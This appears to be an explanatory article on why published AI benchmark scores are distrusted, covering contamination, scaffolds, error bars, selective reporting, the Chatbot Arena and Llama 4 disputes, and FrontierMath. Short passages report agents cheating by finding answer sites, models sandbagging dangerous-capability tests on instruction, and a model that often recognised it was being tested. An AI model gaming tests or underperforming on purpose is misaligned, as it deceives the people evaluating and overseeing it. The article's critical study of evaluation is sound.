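# Why AI benchmark results are distrusted, and what evidence of capability is offered instead

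## What a benchmark score claims and who must be believed

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, and companies use them to advertise new ones. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a horizontal groove that supported a levelling rod. Surveyors measured other heights from it.

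The tasks can be very simple. One question in GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, gives the size of a class and asks for the combined capacity of two schools. The answer is 150, and a program can grade it by comparing two numbers. Tests like this become less useful as models improve. According to Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, the best models solved about 5% of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, when it appeared in 2021, and more than 90% by 2024. Evaluators call such a test saturated because it no longer distinguishes between strong models. Many newer benchmarks therefore set longer jobs, often in programming, and give them to agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a file editor or a web browser.

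Suppose a company announces that its new model scores "80% on 500 coding tasks". The reader has to take somebody's word at each of the usual steps in producing such a score.

### Where the 80% comes from

The reader has to trust that whoever wrote or collected the 500 tasks chose ones that require the ability in the test's name. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Eriksson and colleagues cite a medical case in which it failed. A model that seemed to recognize collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy was recognizing chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, which appeared in most of the positive images. Its performance dropped by over 20% once researchers removed the images with drains. The 500 coding tasks might contain a similar shortcut, or they might be a fair test of something narrower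 than the reader supposes, such as repairing small faults in well-known programs.

The reader also has to trust the developer that the model in the announcement is the one on sale, and that it was not trained on the benchmark's tasks. When test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, this is called contamination. Eriksson and colleagues describe a clear case found in 2023 by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. OpenAI's GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the programming-contest site Codeforces before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy problems added later. The model had probably memorized the older answers. Outsiders can seldom make such a clear comparison, and developers rarely help. A 2024 survey of 30 models, cited in the same review, found that only nine came with any report of overlap between training and test data.

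The usual defense is a held-out test, whose organizers withhold the questions from the model's developer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started one in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation program. It gives models blind data to process, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026). A held-out test requires readers to trust the developer less and the organizers more.

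A model takes a coding test inside a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions, tools and repeated turns. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that a test of an agent is a test of scaffold and model together. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that on one popular coding benchmark, changing only the scaffold moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by up to 15%. So the 80% is the score of a model with a particular scaffold. If the company printed a rival's score beside its own, the reader also has to trust that the rival's model got an equally good scaffold. A common scaffold makes the comparison cleaner, but a tailored one shows more of what each model can do.

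The computing budget matters for similar reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) shows one model's results on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions improving substantially as it uses more computation per answer. An agent that hits a time or memory limit fails a task it might have finished. For this reason, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs such as building an operating-system kernel from its source code, reset their time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, and saw fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. A reader who accepts a score of 80% trusts the tester to have set sensible limits, and has good reason to ask how much computation each solved task took.

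The number of attempts can change a score more than any of this, and it needs a calculation of its own, which comes below.

A benchmark also needs a grader to decide which answers are correct. For code, the grader is usually a set of automatic tests that run the submitted program; for open-ended work, it is often a second AI model. The reader has to trust whoever built the grader, which can pass wrong answers if it is too weak or fail right ones if it is too rigid. Anthropic mentions tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited an earlier version of Terminal-Bench and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order),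 so a faulty test may give wrong scores and still put models in roughly the right order. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends catching grading errors by comparing automatic grades with human judgments on a representative sample.

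The last step is deciding what to publish. Selective reporting means publishing favorable results, settings or model versions and leaving out the rest, which can mislead even when every published figure is accurate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran one model ten times on the same 500-task coding test in the same scaffold. It averaged 23.9%, and its best run reached 26.4%, so a developer who published only the best run would gain 2.5 points from luck. Leaving out tasks can also change a score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of a benchmark's 500 problems because of trouble with the test infrastructure, which is legitimate if the company discloses it. But if a model solves 400 of 500 tasks, dropping 23 that it failed raises its score from 80% to almost 84%.

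An outsider could in principle repeat the whole procedure, but Eriksson and colleagues cite a detailed study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four supplied scripts for reproducing the results.

### How much of a lead is luck

Even if everyone in this chain is honest and careful, 80% is an estimate. The 500 tasks stand in for a much larger pool of similar tasks that the authors could have chosen, and another 500 would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formula. For a share p of correct answers on n independent questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

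√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to each side gives the usual 95% interval, here from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

Suppose a rival scores 79%. If only the two published scores are available, the errors of both enter the comparison, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, much larger than a one-point lead. When both models have answered the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question. Models tend to miss the same questions, so part of the noise cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.8 points, so the one-point lead still means little. Under the same assumptions, a one-point lead would need a test of about 6,000 tasks to reach the conventional threshold of statistical significance.

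The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If many of the 500 come from the same few software projects, a model that does well on one project gains on dozens of tasks at once, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. On one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

A score on the 500 tasks can be read as a measure of performance on those tasks alone or on similar questions at large. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Two models can differ reliably on the fixed set without differing reliably beyond it, and a buyer nearly always wants to know about the questions at large. Even scores on the fixed set are noisy, because an agent behaves differently from run to run. Bjarnason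 and colleagues ran each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and randomness setting ten times, and the gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Turning off the models' deliberate randomness did not remove the variation. They conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be only noise when it rests on single runs.

Error bars measure only how much a score varies by chance, with the choice of questions and from run to run. They don't show whether a model memorized the answers, because a model that had memorized all 500 would have a very small standard error.

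### One try or five

A model that solves a task 30% of the time has about an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries, since the chance of failing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Its chance of succeeding on all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Specialists call the first measure "pass@5" and the second "pass^5". The same model can therefore score 30%, 83% or nearly zero on the same task, depending on what the tester chooses to count.

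Measured values are less extreme. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on one try, 52.9% in at least one of five tries, and 15.5% on all five. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, the arithmetic above would predict about 88% for at least one success and about 0.5% for five successes. The measured figures are closer together because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and repeated tries change little on those tasks. Readers therefore can't calculate a one-try score from a best-of-five score alone, so the tester has to report both.

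Which measure matters depends on the use. Anthropic suggests counting a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds when a single good solution is enough, and requiring consistent success from an agent that serves customers. But five attempts help only if a person or program can tell which one is right, and users often don't have the grader that a benchmark has.

### Why scores became targets

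Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In AI testing, this problem is called gaming, which means raising a score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. A developer can game a test by tuning a scaffold to the tasks whose results it will publish. When a model games a test on its own, it is usually called cheating. For example, an agent with web access may find a site that hosts the answers, so evaluators have to keep adding to their lists of blocked sites, as Epoch AI explains.

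If engineers try twenty variants of a model and keep whichever scores highest, they select partly for ability and partly, even without intending to, for whatever else raises the score.

The pressure to score well is partly commercial, because a high score is the quickest way to show at a product launch that a model beats its competitors. Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as part of corporate marketing, used to attract customers and investors. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to obtain one high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. Research careers depend on scores too. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that progress in the field often comes less from explanatory theory than from large experiments and benchmark results. Where there is little theory, researchers have to rely more on scores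 to support their claims.

Regulation might lead a company to prefer a low score. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help to determine which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a classification that carries extra duties. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did badly on tests of dangerous abilities when instructed to, while maintaining their results on tests of harmless ones.

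### Wide agreement on the problem

These complaints have long come from more than a few skeptics. Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gathered about 100 critical studies from 2014 to 2024, in fields from computer security to ethnography, and sorted the objections into nine groups. More than half of the studies dated from 2023 or later. Because the review selected studies that criticized benchmarks, it shows how broad the criticism is but not how many benchmarks are bad. *Measuring what matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, reviewed the tests themselves, with 29 experts examining the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks.

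Governments have heard similar criticisms. Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. They describe an "evaluation gap" in which systems often perform impressively in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. They add that most developers neither track nor disclose contamination, and that many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are supposed to, for example because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the answer by a shortcut. One study they cite found that an agent's code worked but needed considerable human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In January 2026, NIST conceded in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible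 testing were "only beginning to emerge". In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed inferring real-world behavior from test results as a persistent difficulty.

People who accept all of this disagree about what to believe instead, and their answers fall into five views. The harshest is that published scores no longer deserve trust, because the party that profits from a high score controls most of the steps behind it. Defenders of benchmarks hold that scores are still informative when many are read together and their known errors are taken into account. Advocates of hidden tests want someone other than the developer to hold the questions and run the test. Others trust results that anyone can check, regardless of who announces them, such as a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Still others would judge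 AI by the paid work it completes and by what happens when people use it, instead of by tests.

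## The case that published scores no longer deserve trust

The harshest critics argue that a developer can raise its published score without improving its model, often without breaking any rule, and that readers cannot tell when it has. They seldom accuse companies of inventing scores. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) make a political version of this argument, saying that high scores bring a company prestige, customers and public trust, and that the richest laboratories are best placed to get them. They conclude that readers should be skeptical of talk about near-human "reasoning", because the people who promote it profit most from it. Branford and Kraft admit that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove. They attribute most of the harm to ordinary practices that each company can defend on its own.

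### Publishing the best of many versions

Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, each with a true level of 80% on the 500 coding tasks from the earlier example, and publishes only the highest score. The standard error is about 1.8 points. Any one version has about a 7% chance of scoring at least 1.5 standard errors above its true level, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. On average, the highest of the ten scores is 1.54 standard errors, or 2.8 points, above the true level. The company would then announce 82.8% for a model no better than the nine it discarded, even though every answer behind that score is genuine.

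This calculation assumes that the ten versions' errors are independent, but versions of one model tend to miss the same questions. An easy draw of questions therefore raises all their scores together, and picking the highest score benefits only from the luck that differs between them. Yang and Chen (2026) model this effect statistically in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* In their model, if the versions' scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). They measured ρ in five versions of a small Qwen model, using a score that combined GSM8K with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It was 0.46 when they treated the individual questions as the random sample and 0.92 when they treated MMLU's subjects that way. The table applies both values to the 500-task example.

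| Versions tried | Expected gain, independent errors | Correlation 0.46 | Correlation 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.1 points | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 27 | 3.6 points | 2.6 | 1.0 |

Luck alone adds a few points at most, but that is enough to reverse a close ranking. Readers can't correct for it because companies don't publish how many versions they tried or how correlated those versions were. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden versions a published lead could survive. They examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found that ordinary statistical error could explain 391 of them, even if the developer had tried only one version. Of the three larger leads, one lost its statistical support once they assumed three hidden versions. On a later edition of the same leaderboard, they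 found a lead that survived every adjustment they tried.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of private testing concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns these "battles" into scores. On the usual scale, a model with score A beats a model with score B with probability

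1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles, and a lead of 11 points means winning a little under 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies could test private versions of a model on the Arena, keep the results to themselves and publish only the version they preferred. The researchers assembled records of two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find models that companies were testing under temporary names, they also collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. They found another 16 from Meta in the Arena's separate ranking for image tasks.

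The paper is less clear about how much this helps. In one passage, testing ten versions in simulations raised the best score by about 100 points; in another, testing twenty raised it by about 50. These figures imply very different assumptions about how much the versions' scores vary. For the best of ten to be 100 points above the average, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a 50-point gain from twenty versions requires only about 27.

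Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model to the live Arena twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they say they began the study after one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

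LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the 100-point figure. The site's operators point out that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, so its result depends on that choice, not on Arena data. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and say it fades as new votes after release dilute the lucky early ones. They add that the two identical copies scored within each other's margins of error, that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that they published this policy in March 2024.

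The operators have the better case on the part of the gain that comes from luck. The two identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 10. By the arithmetic above, the best of ten such copies would on average score about 16 points too high, far less than 100. In their reply, the operators dispute the size of the advantage and who could use it, but they accept that companies tested privately and published selectively. They promised that when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, they would label its scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in.

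New votes also can't remove the gain a developer gets by choosing the version whose style voters like best. The operators regard this selection as a service because it helps developers find their best models. That is fair if the voters' taste matches the ability that readers care about.

Access to the Arena's data may help even more than private testing. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. When they trained models on mixtures containing different shares of this data, raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests in the Arena's style, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result is not direct evidence about human votes. The controlled experiment still shows that training on material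 resembling a test can double a score on that test with little benefit on other tasks. Branford and Kraft mention a similar suspicion that developers choose training examples to resemble the tasks in SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, but they give no example of a developer doing so.

### Llama 4

A published score can come from a model that differs from the one the public gets. In April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* announced two models that anyone could download. Meta advertised one of them, Maverick, with an Arena score of 1417, which it attributed to an "experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick received a different version.

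The Arena's operators then released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder (2025), that version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), the operators complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters. When they tested the downloadable version, it ranked below older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place.

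Meta had some defense. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. A careful reader of the launch post could have noticed the word, but could not have known what it would mean for the ranking.

A more serious accusation spread at the same time, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* traces it to a post whose writer claimed to have resigned over the matter. Meta's head of generative AI denied it at once, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). No evidence for the accusation has emerged beyond the post and the model's disappointing performance, which has other possible explanations.

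Some readers have taken a later remark by Yann LeCun as confirmation. LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His remark describes substituting models and is not evidence for or against the charge of training on test questions. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun had also had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving to start a company with a rival approach. Meta's own post is better evidence of the substitution, since it mentions the experimental version. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reports that the company later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions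 to raise its scores.

### Choosing the benchmarks

A developer with only one version of its model can still choose which benchmarks to report. If two equally good models are tested on twenty benchmarks and chance decides each winner, each model will come first on about ten. Each developer can then publish a table of only its wins, and every figure in both tables will be correct. Developers can also choose which scaffold, computing budget and number of attempts to report, and a footnote that names the chosen settings doesn't disclose the others they tried.

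Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark mentioned in the launch announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A buyer comparing new models from two companies would often have found few tests that both had reported.

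Companies also labelled the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under "reasoning" or the ability to act as an agent, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Companies continued to cite benchmarks with known faults. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in the dataset came after that report.

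Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. The data fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if companies had chosen their benchmarks honestly, because developers build models for different purposes and new abilities need new tests. All twelve strategic-planning benchmarks in the dataset, for example, dated from 2025. The study could include only the results that companies published, so it shows that readers have little basis for comparison, but not that companies hid bad scores.

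### Paying for the test

The questions that still separate the best AI models are expensive to write. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem. A question is most informative when it is close to the limit of what current AI models can do. As they improve, fewer experts can write such questions, and the cost of each rises faster and faster. Independent organizations tend to spend too little on good tests, because everyone else can learn from the results and whoever pays captures only part of the value. AI developers have the money to pay for the questions and a use for them.

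Critics cite FrontierMath most often. Epoch AI commissioned expert mathematicians to write the benchmark's problems, which are much harder than those in older mathematics benchmarks. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved over 25% of FrontierMath with a large computing budget, when no other model had solved more than 2%. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organizations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, and only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training on the problems. Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out portion.

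In April 2025, after OpenAI released o3 to the public, Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath and measured about 10%, which was about 15 points below the earlier score. Chance cannot easily explain the gap. If the earlier score came from the 180 problems in an early version of the benchmark and Epoch AI's came from the 290 in a later version, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points.

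The discrepancy has several innocent explanations. Epoch AI itself suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computation per problem, and that the two sets of problems differed. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for speed and everyday use between demonstrating it in December and selling it. OpenAI's original chart had included a lower figure, for a more modest setting, that was close to Epoch AI's result.

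The low rerun score is weak evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems it could see. If it had, the released model would probably have remembered some of the answers and done well on those problems in Epoch AI's rerun too, though the company might have trained the two versions differently. The record does show that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see much of it, that the public did not know this when the benchmark appeared, and that the headline score overstated what customers could get. Branford and Kraft hold that such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", whether or not anyone misused it, because readers had to rely on a private promise that they did not know existed.

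### Tests that nobody outside can see

Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks in their dataset that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. OpenAI cited ten of its own. More than half of the 36 dated from 2025, so the practice seems to be growing. Others can repeat a test when the company publishes its questions, but readers have only the company's summary of results on a private test.

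Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was harder for outsiders to check. They could expose the Llama 4 substitution because anyone could download the released version and the Arena could test it. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it was available only through the company's own app and website, with a private preview for selected partners. Meta said it had matched Maverick's abilities using less than a tenth of the computing power, but outsiders cannot repeat that comparison without the company's records. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognized when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed. Meta then investigated and found early signs that this affected the model's behavior on a small share of safety tests, but decided that it was no reason to delay the release.

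None of this shows that Meta's new figures were wrong, and its launch table did not seem designed only to make the model look good. Kahn notes that Muse Spark scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3%. He still said the results would have to hold up under independent testing, citing Llama 4 as the reason.

Companies also have a good reason to keep test questions private, since publishing them risks contamination, but they can still explain how they ran the test. Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing the questions makes a benchmark less useful over time, while publishing the procedure makes it more trustworthy. A company could state how many tasks its internal test contains, who wrote and graded them, and how many versions of the model it tried, without revealing the questions.

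### How inflation by some discredits everyone

The argument so far gives reasons to doubt particular scores. The economic argument extends the doubt to developers who have done nothing wrong.

Suppose that half of all developers inflate their scores by ten points, the other half report honestly, and readers can't tell which is which. The average inflation is five points, so a sensible reader subtracts five from every score. An honest developer whose model scores 78% publishes 78%, while an inflating developer whose model truly scores 70% publishes 80%. After the reader subtracts five points from each, the scores are 73% and 75%, and the worse model still ranks higher. The honest developer has lost five points because others inflated their scores, and the inflating developer keeps five of the ten it added.

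Incentives make the problem worse, because each developer gains by inflating its own score. Suppose ten of twenty developers inflate their scores by ten points, and readers subtract the average inflation of 5 points from every score. If an eleventh developer starts inflating by ten points, the average rises to 5.5. That developer's adjusted score rises by 9.5 points, and every other developer's falls by half a point. George Akerlof described the same mechanism in the used-car market in 1970. Buyers who cannot spot the bad cars offer an average price for all of them, which drives the good ones from the market. If every developer inflated by exactly ten points, readers could subtract ten and recover the true scores, but they cannot do this when only some developers inflate and readers don't know which.

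A larger test would not correct for inflated scores. Esposito and Zhang write a score as the sum of true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. In the example, the bias is either zero or ten points, which gives it a standard deviation of five. The sampling error on 500 tasks is only 1.8 points, and adding tasks reduces that error but not the bias. A reader who wants to know which company has the better model therefore learns far more from finding out which companies inflate their scores than from another thousand questions.

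The half and the ten points are assumptions. Llama 4 and FrontierMath show that a headline score can be well above what the released product achieves, but two famous cases are not enough to estimate an industry average. The amount of inflation varies, since private selection may add a point or two and a substituted model far more. The argument also holds only if readers cannot tell honest scores from inflated ones. When an outsider can rerun the test on the released model, as the Arena's operators did with Maverick, readers can correct that company's score without discounting the others.

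## The case that scores still carry information

Defenders of benchmarks concede that many published AI scores are too high, but argue that the scores can still rank models correctly and show the right trend over the years. Similarly, a kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too high still shows which of two parcels is heavier, and whether a parcel has gained weight since last week.

### Why a flawed test can rank models correctly

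Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, published a book on benchmarks in 2026. He thinks they are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", in the words of Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article he wrote for the institute about the book, he accepts all the usual complaints, including that benchmarks narrow research and mislead people who compare machines with humans.

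He also calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, because a researcher who keeps adjusting a model after seeing its test results gradually fits it to that particular test. AI researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and competed on them for years. ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories such as dog breeds, still guided real improvements for nearly a decade, although by the statisticians' reasoning much of the progress from such competition should have been an illusion. Popular models ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a test with tiny pictures in only ten categories, as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet ranking carried over to many other collections of images.

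The scores themselves didn't carry over, even between similar collections. Hardt concludes that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

Models can be ranked correctly even when their scores are wrong. Suppose that a tenth of a test's official answers are wrong at random, and that no model ever gives the same wrong answer. A model that can solve 80% of the questions then scores 72%, and one that can solve 75% scores 67.5%. The better model still leads, by 4.5 points instead of 5. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that when annotators are unreliable, the best policy for comparing models is to collect a single answer per question. With a budget for 3,000 judgments, a test builder should therefore collect one on each of 3,000 questions rather than three on each of 1,000. This works only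 if the errors affect all models equally. If the wrong official answers happen to match the answers one model tends to give, that model can still be ranked in the wrong place.

### Old models, new questions

Researchers can check whether a ranking depends on particular questions by writing new ones of the same kind. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures for collecting and labeling pictures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet pictures and 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 ones.

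Models scored lower on the new ImageNet test than on the old one, but their ranking hardly changed, and a gain on the old test went with a slightly larger gain on the new one. If years of competition had mainly fitted models to the old pictures, the newest and most finely tuned models should have lost the most. Recht and his colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures rather than to overuse of the old test. Other researchers later built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. They trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and Hardt reports that the ranking was the same.

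Those models had learned only from pictures that researchers chose for them. Language models learn from much of the web, where test questions circulate, so a retest from 2024 is more relevant to them. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, had people write roughly 1,200 new school arithmetic problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K (an early draft of the study said 13), and in several model families nearly every size of model did worse. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing.

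If every model's score fell by 8 points, the ranking would stay the same, but if only one family's scores fell that far, any rival less than 8 points behind would overtake it. GSM1k therefore supports the defenders of benchmark scores when the gap between two models is wide, but gives no reason to rely on a lead of two or three points.

### Giving every model the same practice

A developer can also train a model on the type of task in a test without using the test's own questions, and the model will then do well on fresh questions of that type too. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task" and treats it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between models misleading. Hardt compares it to an exam in which a weaker student beats a stronger one by preparing better.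 His remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before the test.

The three researchers tried this on 56 models, which they divided into those trained before and after November 2023. At about that time, developers began to describe training practices that brought models closer to the tests, such as mixing question-and-answer material into the early stages of training. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

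A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used in its main training, c marks the point where models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. θ was about 7 points on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

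Then they trained every model on the same practice examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a point, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved far more, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar examples.

The researchers also produced the effect on purpose by giving some older models extra practice. Those models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 higher on GSM8K than the same models without the practice. When the researchers trained both groups equally, the leads disappeared. Another experiment suggests that memorized answers were not the main cause. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers put the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Only the format had changed, so the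 newer models seem to have been better at handling it.

These results partly support the critics of benchmarks, because nearly all of the newer models' apparent gain at a given computing budget came from practice rather than better methods. But after equal practice, scores still rose as larger models were trained on more data, and they tracked computation more closely than before. On MMLU, the equation explained 98.9% of the variation in scores, up from 94.3% before the correction.

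Equal practice also makes different benchmarks agree more on how models rank. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Without extra practice, the average tau was 0.52, so two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. With equal practice, it rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of model pairs, and tau improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

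That study tested small models, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and measured their performance after further training. Buyers may care more about how a model performs as sold. Testers also need enough access to train the model, which outsiders often lack for the leading commercial ones. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need a separate set of practice examples with answers. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and reports a similar gain in agreement between GSM8K and another mathematics test, MathQA.

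Hardt's claim that rankings hold up thus fits ImageNet, and language models after equal practice, better than it fits the tables in launch announcements. Without equal practice, rankings can differ widely even when two sets of questions cover the same subject. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) found that models at the top of a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could fall nearly to the bottom on another benchmark's questions about it, which asked for the best ending to a passage. The change of format may explain much of that, given what happened with ARC and HellaSwag, but a reader who saw only one of the two tables would not have known how different the other ranking was.

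### How an index combines many tests

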